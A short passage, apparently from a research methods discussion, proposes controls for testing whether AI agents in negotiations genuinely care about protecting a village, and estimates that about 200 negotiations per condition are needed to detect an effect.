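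The agents might protect the village simply because developers had trained them to be kind. Researchers could test this by replacing the village with something the agents had no reason to care about, such as repainting a fence, while keeping the points the same. They could also run the talks without giving any agent points for the village. It would also be better to instil the concern through further training than through the prompt, because an agent might treat a prompted instruction as part of a role. After the talks, the agent could choose privately between helping the village and earning more points for its own project. If it still chose the village, its concern would have survived even if it had lost the negotiation.

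Researchers would need about 200 negotiations under each version of the rules to reliably detect that a rule change raised the village's chance of protection from 10% to 20%. With 30 under each version, they would usually miss the effect.
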